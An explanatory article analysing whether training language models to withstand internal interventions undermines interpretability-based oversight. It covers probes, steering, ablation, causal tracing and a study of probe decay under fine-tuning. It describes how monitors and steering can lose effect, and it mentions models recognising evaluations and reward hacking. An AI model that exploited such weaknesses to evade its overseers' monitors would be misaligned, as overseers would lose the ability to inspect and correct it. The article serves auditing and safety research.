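# Does training a model to absorb internal interventions make it harder to audit?

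## How do overseers use a model's internal states?

Overseers are the people and automated monitors whose job is to find out what a model is doing and whether people intended it. For language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, overseers now check the numbers inside the model, called its internal states, as well as the text it produces. Their methods come from interpretability, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs. Overseers read internal states with small classifiers. They also change these states deliberately and observe how the model's behaviour changes. Some recent training methods affect this second technique, because they teach a model to produce the same output while its internal states are being disturbed. Whether such a model is harder to audit depends on what each tool measures.

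### Layers, the residual stream and fine-tuning

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. It then passes these vectors through a series of layers. The vector at a given layer and token position is called a hidden state, or activation. GPT-2 XL, a 2019 OpenAI model used in many interpretability experiments, has 48 layers and vectors of 1,600 numbers.

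A layer adds to the hidden state and does not replace it. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write the step for one token position as

h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

where h(l) is the hidden state after layer l. The term a(l) comes from attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and m(l) comes from a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. Researchers call the running sum the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and writes to it, and the model computes its next-token prediction from the last hidden state at the last position. The same additive logic holds at a finer grain: as Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, describe it, a single MLP neuron adds one fixed vector to the stream, scaled by how strongly the neuron fires. This is why so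 many oversight tools consist of adding or subtracting vectors. Whatever a component (or an overseer) writes at an early layer stays in the sum for later layers to pick up, unless something else writes its opposite.

After training a model on a large body of general text, developers usually train it further on narrower examples, for instance to follow instructions or to refuse dangerous requests. This is fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced a much cheaper variant, low-rank adaptation, which freezes an original weight matrix W₀ and trains two thin matrices, B and A, beside it. For an input x the model then computes

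W₀x + BAx

The rank r is the inner dimension that B and A share. For a square matrix 12,288 numbers wide, the width of GPT-3, a rank of 4 leaves 98,304 numbers to train instead of about 151 million. B starts at zero, so training starts from the original model. After training, the developer can merge BA into W₀ and later subtract it to recover the original model, so an auditor can compare the model before and after training.

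At rank one, BAx is a fixed vector multiplied by a number that depends on the input. A rank-one adapter on a matrix that writes to the residual stream therefore adds a learned vector to that stream. This means fine-tuning can easily produce the kind of change that overseers make by hand, or its reverse.

### Reading hidden states with probes

A probe is a small classifier that reads a property from hidden states. The usual kind is linear:

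p = σ(w·h + b)

Here h is the hidden state, w is a direction in the same space, b is a constant, and σ maps the result to a number between 0 and 1. The dot product w·h measures how far the hidden state lies along w. Fitting a probe requires labelled examples but doesn't change the model's weights.

In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) compared two common ways to find w on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta. Logistic regression searches for the w and b that best separate the two classes of example. The difference-of-means method computes w directly, by taking the average hidden state of examples with the property and subtracting the average of examples without it. For deception, Bajwa and Poesio presented each of 306 true facts twice, once under a system prompt (the standing instructions) that described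 the assistant as honest and once under a prompt that described it as deceptive. The assistant's reply was the same unfinished sentence both times. They fitted the probe only on hidden states from that shared sentence, so it could not simply pick up the word "deceptive" from the instructions.

The standard measure of a probe's performance is the AUC, also written AUROC, which is the chance that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose a probe for deception scores two deceptive replies 0.9 and 0.4, and two honest ones 0.5 and 0.1. Three of the four possible pairs are in the right order, so the AUC is 0.75. The AUC depends only on order, so it needs no alarm threshold, which is why Bajwa and Poesio prefer it. This can also mislead, because if further training lowers every score by the same amount, the AUC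 stays the same, while a deployed monitor with a fixed threshold may stop raising alarms.

Probes are attractive as monitors mainly because they need little computation. Bajwa and Poesio cite a probe for high-stakes conversations that rivalled fine-tuned language-model monitors while using up to a million times less computation. *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), from Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, describes probes that flag reward hacking in real time. Reward hacking means gaming a task's scoring instead of doing the task.

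A probe can still score well by detecting the wrong property. Earlier probes for truth failed on sentences as simple as negations, which suggests that they had detected something that only correlated with truth in the training examples. Bajwa and Poesio tried to prevent one such error when they built their data on sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy. In 29% of their negative examples, the user was right and agreement was honest, so a probe that detected only agreement would misclassify them. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* reports that a model encodes the same trait differently depending on the persona that a prompt has given it, and that probes work better under some personas than others. A probe can therefore lose accuracy without any change to the weights, and the decay of frozen probes after further training adds to that loss.

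Newer tools for reading hidden states do not require overseers to choose a property to look for in advance. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one language model to turn a hidden state into a text description and a second to rebuild the hidden state from that description. A more accurate reconstruction means the description carried more of the information in the hidden state. They used the method in the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases where the model's hidden states represented the situation as a test although its output never mentioned one.

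### Steering and directional ablation

An internal intervention is a deliberate change to a hidden state while the model is running. In steering, the overseer adds a vector:

h → h + αv

The number α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes the other way. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, made v from multiple-choice questions. One of these asks whether the model consents to a change that would make it speak in more slang. Each question appears twice, ending once with the letter of the answer that displays the behaviour and once with the other letter. The researchers record the hidden state at that letter in both versions, subtract, and average the differences over the whole set of questions:

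v = average of [h(question, matching answer) − h(question, opposite answer)]

Everything that the two versions share cancels out. They then add v at one layer, at every position after the user's prompt.

In Llama 2 13B Chat, adding the vector for corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) raised the average probability of the corrigible answer from 0.57 to 0.83, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.45. Adding the sycophancy vector lowered the sycophancy score from 0.63 to 0.60 instead of raising it. The same method did have the expected effect on a written answer from the smaller 7B model. When asked about eating only dessert at every meal, the model called it a great idea with the sycophancy vector added and advised against it with the vector subtracted. Scaling the vectors by larger multipliers damaged the quality of the text.

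The effect varies with α, so a test at a single strength is easy to misread. Plotting how often the behaviour occurs at each strength gives a dose-response curve. A model that needs four times the strength for the same change has become more resistant, but an overseer who tried only the old strength could conclude that it is immune. Bajwa and Poesio scaled their vectors so that α = 1 moves the average hidden state without the behaviour exactly to the average with it, which makes different directions comparable.

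Directional ablation removes something instead of adding it. With r a direction of length one, the operation is

h → h − r(r·h)

The dot product r·h measures how much of the hidden state h lies along r, and the formula subtracts that component. If h is (3, 4) and r is (1, 0), the result is (0, 4). In the best-known use, Arditi and colleagues showed in 2024 that a single direction mediates refusal in chat models. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) extracts that direction the same way, by subtracting the mean hidden state over prompts the model answered from the mean over prompts it refused. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found that different kinds of refusal have different directions. But ablating one direction built from a mixture of eleven kinds suppressed refusal broadly, so the different directions share a large component.

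Ablation sets the component along r to zero, which may not be a normal value for that component. According to *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024), ablation removes everything about the concept that a linear classifier could use, but does not guarantee that the model can handle the resulting vector. One model, Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, produced nonsense after ablation. An overseer who sees a behaviour disappear after ablation therefore has to check that the model still works in other respects.

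### Causal tracing

Causal tracing starts from an answer and looks for the hidden states that led to it, whereas steering and ablation start from a direction the overseer already has. Meng and colleagues developed causal tracing, which takes three runs, on factual prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which should continue with "Seattle".

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally, and the researchers save every hidden state.
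2. In the noised run, they add random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens (here "The Space Needle") before the first layer. The noise is three times as large as the ordinary spread of those vectors, and the correct answer becomes much less likely.
3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but put back one saved hidden state, at one layer and one token. The rest of the computation continues from there without further interference.

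Two differences in the probability P of the correct answer summarise the result:

Total effect = P(clean) − P(noised)

Indirect effect = P(restored) − P(noised)

The total effect measures how much damage the noise did, and the indirect effect measures how much of that damage a single hidden state can undo. Repeating the third run for every layer and position produces a map of which hidden states the answer depended on.

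Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the average total effect was 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one hidden state, at layer 15 of the subject's last token, recovered 8.7 points on average, nearly half. This site is in the middle layers and often several words before the prediction, so its strong effect was less expected than those immediately before the prediction. Meng and colleagues then restored the MLP and attention contributions separately, ten layers at a time. At the subject's last token, the MLPs accounted for up to 6.6 points and attention for only 1.6, which is their main evidence that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts.

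The method works only if the noise damages the model's answer. If a model gave the right answer despite the noise, the total effect would be close to zero, and restoring any hidden state would make almost no difference. The map would be blank, even if the model still recalled facts in the same place.

### What a reading shows and what an intervention shows

A successful probe shows that information is present in the hidden states, but not that the model uses it. For example, a network adding two numbers may carry the language of the prompt through every layer, and a probe would find the language even though the sum does not depend on it. To learn whether the model uses a piece of information, someone has to change it and check whether the output changes.

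In practice, the direction that best detects a concept is not always the one that best steers the model. Bajwa and Poesio found that logistic regression gave better detectors for deception and high-stakes awareness, while difference-of-means directions steered better. The reverse was true for sycophancy. The best layer for steering was also sometimes much earlier than the best layer for detection. An excellent AUC therefore doesn't guarantee an overseer that steering along a direction will have much effect.

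When steering produces a behaviour, it shows that the added vector is enough to cause it, but not that the model normally produces it the same way. Ablation comes closer to testing whether the model needs a particular mechanism. Stoehr, Du and colleagues (2024) caution in *Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models* that an effective intervention is necessary but not sufficient for concluding that a function sits in a certain place, since interventions elsewhere may work equally well.

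An intervention that doesn't change the model's behaviour is even harder to interpret. The hidden state may play no part in the behaviour, the overseer may have picked a poor direction or the wrong layer, or another part of the network may have compensated for the change. With an ordinary model, more experiments can usually narrow down that last possibility, but training a model to absorb interventions aims to produce this compensation.

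### Why models that withstand disturbance are in demand

Until recently, much of the work on using models' internal states was confined to the laboratory. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains why Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has moved its interpretability team towards safety work that should be useful sooner. Overseers have relied heavily on a model's outputs and written reasoning, but models now do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic already runs production monitors based on tools that translate internal activity into text, though Lindsey does not consider these tools reliable enough to be a main safeguard. The UK's AI Security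 Institute warns in its *Technical primer* (2026) that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could become less effective as AI develops.

Auditors change a model's internal states as well as read them. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the work of a Google DeepMind team, Nanda (2025) points to Anthropic's work on a Claude Sonnet model that could recognise when it was being evaluated, where simple steering proved more effective than more complex methods. If a model behaves well because its internal states represent the situation as a test, an auditor wants to suppress that representation and see how the model behaves without it. This works only if the model still responds to steering.

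Developers nonetheless have good reasons to want models that respond less to interventions. Anyone who holds a model's weights can ablate the refusal direction, so a developer who releases weights would like the model to keep refusing even then. Developers also want to prevent fine-tuning from giving models bad traits as a side effect. In Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025), training on flawed answers to mathematics problems left a model sycophantic and prone to malicious replies. Subtracting the trait's vector after training reversed the change but made the model less capable. Adding the vector during training and switching it off afterwards worked better. The paper calls this method preventative steering and compares it to a vaccine. Its explanation is that the added vector already supplies the shift that the data would otherwise produce, so training changes the weights less in that direction.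 The two models tested, both small, kept their good behaviour with little or no loss on a general knowledge benchmark.

That result is useful, and it comes from training a network while applying a tool that overseers themselves use. The output may have become insensitive to the intervention (invariance), or the weights may have learned an opposite shift that remains when the intervention stops (compensation). An auditor who later uses the same vector would want to know which happened. The question is whether this kind of training makes overseers lose their ability to read the model's internal states, their ability to change its behavior through those states, or the information itself, and whether any such loss is unavoidable.

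## What does absorbing an intervention change inside a model?

These three losses can occur separately, even in a network with a single hidden value. Suppose that value, h, carries a signal s, which is +1 or −1 with equal chance and might stand for whether a request is harmful. The network multiplies h by a weight w, and its output should equal s. With no disturbance, h = s and the best weight is 1. Steering adds a dose α to h, which moves the output by wα, so w is the slope of the dose-response curve. A probe reads h directly, so w doesn't affect its reading.

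### One value, disturbed at random

During training, the developer adds random noise n to h, with an average of zero and a variance of σ². The average squared error is then

average of (w(s + n) − s)² = (w − 1)² + w²σ²

The first term is the cost of passing on too little of the signal, and the second is the cost of passing on the noise. Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives the best compromise:

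w = 1/(1 + σ²)

When σ = 1, the weight is one half, so a given amount of steering moves the output half as far as before. A probe can still recover s from h as accurately as before, because h still equals s once the noise is off.

Whether this counts as lost leverage depends on what the auditor measures. An input with s = −1 now produces −½ instead of −1, and any dose above 1 still turns the output positive, exactly as it did before. An auditor who records how far the output moves will report that steering has lost half its effect. One who records only the dose at which the answer flips will report no change. (Latent adversarial training, which searches for the worst disturbance up to some size, behaves differently even in this toy: the best weight stays at 1 while that size is below 1 and drops to zero above it.)

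The general result is three decades old. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, considered small, independent, zero-mean noise on a network's inputs. He expanded the output as a series in the noise and showed that training with noise has the same solution as training without it plus a penalty:

error with noise ≈ error + (σ²/2) × average of Σ(∂y/∂x)²

Here the error is half the squared difference from the target, and ∂y/∂x is the response of an output y to a small change in an input x. For a linear network y = wx, the formula holds for noise of any size. The penalty is then σ²w²/2, which again gives the weight 1/(1 + σ²).

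Since the upper layers of a network take a hidden state as their input, the same reasoning applies to noise inside the network. Camuto, Willetts and colleagues (2020), in *Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections*, worked it out for noise added at every layer but the last. For squared error their penalty is

R = ½ × average of Σₖ σₖ²‖Jₖ‖²

where Jₖ holds the derivatives of all outputs with respect to the hidden state at layer k, and ‖Jₖ‖² is the sum of their squares. A small steering vector v at layer k moves the output by roughly Jₖv. The penalty therefore falls on the very quantity that makes a layer steerable. In six-layer networks it outweighed the terms it leaves out, at least early in training. It also falls unevenly. The derivative of a late layer enters the penalty once for every noised layer before it, so the last steps of the computation become the flattest, and an intervention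 anywhere earlier has to pass through them.

### An undisturbed copy elsewhere

Now give the network a second hidden value that also equals s and receives no noise. With weights w₁ on the noised value and w₂ on the clean one, the error is

(w₁ + w₂ − 1)² + w₁²σ²

It reaches zero only at w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 1, however weak the noise. A probe on the first value still recovers s perfectly, but steering that value has no effect, and neither does patching it (replacing it with the value from another input). An auditor who happened to steer the second value would find the full effect.

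The copy need not be perfectly clean. If its noise has variance τ², the first weight becomes

w₁ = (1/σ²) / (1 + 1/σ² + 1/τ²)

With σ² = 1 and τ² = ¼, the noisier value has a weight of 1/6 and the other has a weight of 2/3. Ten copies with noise of variance 1 would each have a weight of 1/11. Steering one of them would move the output by only 1/11 of the dose, while steering all ten together would move it by 10/11. Dropout, a common training method that switches off hidden units at random, encourages this kind of redundancy.

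Whether a transformer still has a clean copy of the disturbed information depends on the disturbance. A fixed steering vector changes activations along only one direction out of thousands. When noise affects every direction at one token position, attention can still retrieve the same information from other positions. Noise in every direction at every position of a layer leaves no clean copy for later layers, because everything they receive has passed through that layer.

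Like the abandoned value, some values in ordinary networks have little or no effect on the output even though a probe can read them. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines vision transformers that count objects. In the final layer, a probe could read the count from the object tokens, but those tokens had no causal influence on the answer. Tokens in the middle layers did influence the answer, although a probe could barely read the count from them. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) split a true/false probe on the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct into the finer features it relied on. Ablating features that mattered to both the probe and the model's behaviour flipped up to 27% of outputs. Ablating the same number of features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and ablating random features flipped 1%.

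Rerouting also seems to happen when no one intends it. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) removed or weakened the refusal direction in the weights of five chat models, which cut their average refusal rate on harmful prompts from 0.90 to 0.06. They then fine-tuned the models on general instruction data, about 0.1% of which was refusals. The refusal rate rose to 0.61, but across all their experiments training restored at most 0.79% of what the edit had removed, so refusal must have come back largely by another route.

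### A signal that can grow

So far the encoding has been fixed, but a real network can also change how strongly it writes the signal. Let h = a·s, with the noise as before. The error is (wa − 1)² + w²σ², which is smallest at

w = a/(a² + σ²)

This is close to 1/a once a is well above σ. The remaining error is σ²/(a² + σ²), which always falls as a grows. With σ = 1, raising a from 1 to 10 reduces the error from 0.5 to about 0.01. The toy model puts no limit on a, though in practice penalties on large weights would.

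This time the training makes a probe's job easier. The gap between the two classes widens from 2 to 2a, so they are easier to tell apart despite other variation in the hidden state. Steering at the old strength has about 1/a of its former effect, and the strength needed to flip the answer rises from 1 to a. At a = 10, an auditor who repeats an old test at its original strength will see almost no effect, but can restore the full effect by multiplying the strength by ten. A newly computed difference-of-means vector also works at the normal strength, because it is a times longer.

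A developer can stop a model from absorbing noise this way by scaling the noise to the signal. *On the Importance of Gaussianizing Representations* (2025) multiplies the noise in each channel of a network by the average distance of the channel's values from their mean. In the toy example that distance is *a*, so the noise grows as fast as the signal, and making the signal larger doesn't help. Training with fixed-size noise may therefore give quite different results from training with scaled noise, even where developers describe both as noise injection.

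### A disturbance that never varies

Suppose instead that the developer adds the same shift ε to h in every training example, and that the network has a bias b, a constant it can add to its output. The error (w(s + ε) + b − s)² averages zero at w = 1 and b = −ε. The network has learned the opposite shift. When training ends and ε disappears, the bias is still there, and under a steering dose α the output is

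y = s + α − ε

Compensation moves the dose-response curve to the right by ε and keeps its slope at 1, whereas invariance lowers the slope. With ε = 2, an input with s = +1 produces −1 once the vector is turned off, so compensation can reverse a behaviour as well as protect it. Preventative steering has the form of compensation. Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) found in *Shifting the Gradient* that adding any vector during training can create pressure against that vector's direction.

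Testing at a single dose cannot distinguish a reduced slope from a negative bias. For an input with s = −1 and a dose of 3, the original network outputs 2, while a network whose slope has fallen to one half and a network with a bias of −1 both output 1. The outputs of these two networks differ at other doses. They are 2 and 3, respectively, at a dose of 5, and −½ and −2 with no steering.

Many disturbances change both the bias and the slope. If the shift has average μ and variance σ², the best solution is w = 1/(1 + σ²) and b = −wμ, so the bias cancels the average shift and the slope gets smaller as the variance grows. For example, a vector with ε = 2 that is active in a random half of the training examples produces a shift with an average of 1 and a variance of 1, so the network learns a slope of ½ and a bias of −½.

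Compensation also requires that the weights can express the opposite shift. Without a bias, the best response to a constant ε is w = 1/(1 + ε²), the same as for noise of that size, so training produces invariance instead of compensation. This matters because many language models have few bias terms. Glass and colleagues point out that directional ablation can be folded exactly into a weight matrix, but a constant offset cannot. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) gives a related limit. Fine-tuning a layer changes what the layer adds to the residual stream but not what bypasses it, so steering and fine-tuning can express different functions. A matrix can still approximate a constant offset by acting on parts of the hidden state that hardly vary between inputs, so trained models should compensate approximately, with some loss of slope.

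The effect on a probe depends on which layers learn the opposite shift. If the layers after the injection point learn it, h is unchanged. If the layers before that point learn it, h becomes s − ε and every score from a frozen probe moves with it, but this would not show up in the AUC.

### Why a causal trace can go blank

A causal trace becomes fainter as the model tolerates more of the noise. Suppose a model completes a fact correctly with probability 0.60 in the clean run. Adding noise to the subject lowers this to 0.10, and restoring one hidden state raises it to 0.45. The total effect is the drop of 0.50 and the indirect effect is the gain of 0.35, so restoring this state recovers 70% of the lost probability.

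Further training then makes the model tolerate the noise. The clean score is still 0.60, but the noised score is now 0.55, so restoring a state can raise the score by at most 0.05 if it never lifts it above the clean score. That assumption could fail, because a restored run combines one clean state with noisy ones, which no ordinary input produces. If the same state still recovers 70% of the damage, its indirect effect is 0.035, a tenth of what it was, and the contrast between this site and all others has shrunk by the same factor.

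Meng and colleagues had the same problem when they used weaker noise. Reducing it from three times the ordinary spread of the token vectors to one times that spread made the total effects very small and the indirect effects hard to make out. An auditor can raise the noise until the noised score is near 0.10 again, but noise that strong may damage much more than the memory of one fact.

Swapping the subject instead of adding noise avoids this difficulty. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes running the model on "The Colosseum is in", inserting a hidden state saved from "The Eiffel Tower is in", and checking whether the answer changes from Rome to Paris. Training against random noise doesn't teach a model to ignore which landmark the prompt names, so the two runs still differ. If the map is blank under noise but clear under swapped subjects,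 the model has probably just learned to tolerate noise. If it is blank under both, several sites may carry the fact, so changing any one of them isn't enough to change the answer.

### Telling the changes apart

The last two changes are drift and erasure. In drift, the network keeps using the signal at full strength but moves it to a direction at an angle θ from the old one. A frozen probe picks up only a fraction cos θ of the signal, and the old steering vector keeps only that fraction of its effect. Both fall to half at 60 degrees and to zero at 90. In erasure, the hidden state no longer depends on s. No probe can do better than guessing, and the difference of means is zero, so there is no vector to re-estimate. Later layers may still respond to the old direction, in which case steering works even though no probe can read s at that site.

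The table gives the pattern that the toy predicts for each change, with every test at the original site.

| Change | Frozen probe | Refit probe | Old vector, old dose | Re-estimated vector | Wider doses of the old vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower output weight | Works | Works | Weaker | Equally weak | Full effect at 1 + σ² times the dose |
| Drift | Weakens, fails at 90° | Works | Weakens, none at 90° | Full effect | Full effect at 1/cos θ times the dose, none at 90° |
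| Rerouting | Works | Works | No effect | No effect | No effect, but another site responds |
| Rescaling | Works, with more extreme scores | Works, more sharply | About 1/a of the effect | Full effect | Full effect at about a times the dose |
| Compensation | Ranks correctly, but scores may all shift | Works | Same change, from a shifted start | Same as the old vector | Same slope, curve moved by ε |
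| Erasure | Fails | Fails | May or may not work | Cannot be estimated | May or may not work |

No single column is enough to tell these changes apart. A frozen probe can fail because of drift or erasure, and only refitting it shows which. A steering vector can stop working because of drift, rerouting or strong rescaling. Re-estimating the vector shows whether the cause is rerouting. If it isn't, the frozen probe distinguishes drift from strong rescaling.

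The refit probe has to be simple, and the auditor has to test it on held-out examples. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that a sufficiently flexible probe can score well by exploiting noise even when the information is absent. The auditor could then mistake erased information for information whose representation had only drifted.

The re-estimated vector needs more care because the method used to find it can create the effect it is supposed to measure. The table assumes a difference of means, but some researchers instead search for the direction that changes the output most. Makelov and colleagues show that this search can find a vector halfway between a disconnected direction, which varies with the concept but doesn't affect anything downstream, and a dormant direction, which could change the output but normally doesn't vary with the concept. That vector both varies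 with the concept and can change the output.

In the toy model with a clean copy, suppose the abandoned site holds two values, h₁ = s, which the output ignores, and h₃ = 0, which the output would multiply by 2 if it were nonzero. An auditor patches from an input with s = +1 into one with s = −1, but only along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₃. The inputs differ along that direction only because of h₁, but the patch adds 1 to both values, so the output changes from −1 to +1. Patching the whole site doesn't change the output, because h₃ is zero for both inputs. An auditor who used only the optimised direction would therefore conclude that the model still relies on a site it has stopped using.

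Makelov and colleagues found such a direction in a language model that had to choose which of two names completed a sentence. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) recounts that patching this direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, while patching the entire MLP layer gave −8% on the same measure. Comparing a direction's effect with that of its whole site is an easy check, but it isn't decisive. The direction that Makelov and colleagues did validate also had a larger effect than its whole site, and other researchers have replied that effects through dormant pathways can still be meaningful.

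### Where the toy model fails

Unlike the toy's straight-line output, a deep network's output can be curved. Bishop notes that the best possible output under squared error is the average of the target given the input. For a noised h, that average is tanh(h/σ²). With σ = ½ and s = −1, a dose of 0.5 moves this output only from −0.999 to −0.964, whereas the linear toy predicts a change of 0.4. A dose of 1.5 takes it to +0.964. Such a network barely responds to small doses but is fully steerable by larger ones, so a single slope no longer describes its response. A flat stretch followed by a steep rise can also look like a shifted curve, which makes invariance harder to distinguish from compensation.

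A network can learn to compensate even for zero-mean noise. A rectifying neuron outputs zero for any negative input, so at an input of zero, noise with σ = 1 raises its average output from 0 to about 0.40, and later layers adapt to the extra 0.40 during training. *Paradoxical noise preference in RNNs* (Eckstein and Srinivasan, 2026) reports evidence of this in recurrent networks, which feed their own state back into themselves, on tasks from computing a sine to navigating a maze. Networks trained with enough noise before the activation function performed best with some noise still present, often about as much as in training, and removing it biased their outputs. Small feedforward networks behaved the same way, but recurrent networks trained with noise after the activation function performed best with none. Noise on a transformer's residual stream comes after one layer's activation function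 and before the next one's, so it is unclear which result applies.

The penalty also depends on the error used in training. Language models train on cross-entropy, which penalises low probability on the correct token. For this error, Camuto and colleagues' penalty multiplies each squared derivative by p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability. This factor is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.01 at p = 0.99, so a model can reduce the penalty by becoming more confident, without becoming less sensitive internally.

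Transformers also rescale the hidden state to a standard size before each attention and MLP step. If the hidden state grows by a factor a, the rescaling divides everything in it by a, including any fixed steering vector, which becomes weaker even though no output weight has changed. The effect of a dose then depends on everything else in the hidden state, so an auditor has to report the dose relative to the hidden state's size.

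Deeper models can respond to an intervention in a way that the toy model cannot represent. Makelov and colleagues cite earlier work in which normally inactive components took over when an auditor ablated something upstream. This kind of backup appears only while the intervention is running, so it is different from a lower weight or a fixed bias.

Finally, the toy model assumes that training reaches the best weights, but fine-tuning often stops earlier. In the example with a clean copy, any noise eventually moves the whole weight to the copy. When the noise is weak, the speed of this move is proportional to σ², so halving σ makes it take about four times as long. After a short fine-tuning run, a model may be anywhere between its old solution and the predicted one, and the patterns in the table will then appear only in part.

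## How much do probes decay under ordinary fine-tuning?

Ordinary fine-tuning, with no internal interventions, can make a probe stop working. It changes the model's weights and therefore its hidden states, so a probe fitted to the old states may be inaccurate on the new ones. If this happens often, a probe that fails after invariance training may have failed because of fine-tuning in general rather than the training for invariance.

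### Frozen probes after twelve kinds of update

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested probes on two open-weight chat models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The probes classified prompts by four properties: whether the prompt is harmful, whether the stakes are high, whether it contains personal information, and whether a model should refuse it or it only resembles prompts that a model should refuse. Each probe was a logistic regression on the hidden state at the prompt's last token, at one of six layers. Duan fitted five probes for every combination of model, property and layer, each on a different random subsample, then froze the probes and updated the models in twelve ways.

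Five of the updates were forms of quantisation, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits so that it takes less memory to run. Three were low-rank adapters (LoRA), trained on general instructions, on safe refusals and on rewriting text to remove personal information. Three more were the same adapters merged into the model's weights. The last, QLoRA, trained a safety adapter on top of a model already quantised to 4 bits.

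A cell is one combination of model, monitor, update, layer and probe. Duan completed 2,520 of the 2,880 planned cells, because Gemma lacked public checkpoints for three of the quantisation methods. For each cell,

ΔAUC = AUC after the update − AUC before it

A big drop is a fall in AUC of at least 0.05. An operational failure is an AUC below 0.70 after the update, regardless of the starting AUC. Only probes with an AUC of at least 0.75 before the update were eligible, and all 2,520 met this threshold.

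| Update | Cells | Median ΔAUC | Big drops | Operational failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation, INT8 and NF4 | 480 | −0.002 | 1.46% | 0% |
| Quantisation, weights only | 240 | −0.006 | 3.33% | 0% |
| Quantisation, weights and activations | 120 | −0.006 | 0.83% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.33% | 13.75% |
| Merged LoRA | 720 | −0.038 | 43.19% | 13.75% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.75% | 13.75% |

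The split held when Duan moved the cut-off between −0.03 and −0.07, with quantisation staying below 7% and every kind of fine-tuning above 35%. Merging an adapter made almost no difference, so the cause is the change in the weights, not how the developer serves the model. The percentages are less certain than you might expect from 2,520 cells, because the 1,680 fine-tuning cells come from only four adapters per model, which the merged versions reuse.

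The kind of monitor mattered a great deal too. Over all twelve updates, big drops occurred in 57.1% of cells for personal information, 35.9% for harmful requests, 21.0% for high stakes and 7.9% for refusal. Part of this spread comes from the AUC scale, which compresses differences near 1. Suppose the scores of each class follow a bell curve, with equal widths and with centres d widths apart. Then

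AUC = Φ(d/√2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The refusal probes started at a median AUC of 0.993 and the privacy probes at 0.848, so a drop of 0.05 removes 35% of d in the first case and only 19% in the second. A real gap remains. The median drops were 0.005 for refusal and 0.089 for privacy, which convert to losses of roughly 8% and 31%.

Duan suggests two explanations for the privacy probe's decay. Personal information may be a fine-grained feature of the text, which fine-tuning displaces more easily than a broad one like harmfulness, and the privacy adapters may have retrained the feature that the probe reads. The second explanation can't be a general rule, because the safety adapters left the refusal probes mostly intact.

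### Whether the signal moved or vanished

To test whether the information survived, Duan refitted probes on the updated models in 42 cells. The median refit probe recovered 98.1% of the AUC that the frozen probe had lost. At that rate, a probe that fell from 0.90 to 0.80 would return to about 0.898. Keeping the original probe and fitting a linear map on unlabelled examples also worked in every cell that needed it. By the diagnostic table above, this is drift, not erasure.

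A median reveals little about the worst cells, and a refit probe may use a different copy of the information from the one the old probe read. But other evidence also suggests that ordinary training seldom makes a property unreadable to probes, and can make it easier to read. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) measured how well probes could read information set up by the prompt across the public checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B, an open model. Probe accuracy rose from 0.787 in the base model to 0.953 after supervised fine-tuning, then levelled off. During reinforcement learning on code, the rate at which a related model itself recalled such information fell from 0.590 to 0.510, while refit probes showed no detectable trend.

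### Probes carried to distilled models

Heavier training does not necessarily damage probes more. In distillation, developers train one model on text written by a stronger one. A family of smaller models was trained this way on 800,000 samples from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, and Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, tested whether probes still worked after distillation. For each of four Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, Tsatsos trained a probe to detect unsafe requests and applied it unchanged to the distilled model and to the base model developer's own chat model.

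The prompts came from XSTest, a set of 450 in which safe and unsafe requests share alarming words (killing a Python process versus killing a person). Tsatsos always tested a probe on types of prompt that were not in its training data. The AUC on the base models was between 0.878 and 0.931. It changed by −0.011 to +0.010 on the distilled models and by −0.006 to +0.027 on the chat models. On a second set of prompts, it changed by −0.015 to +0.053.

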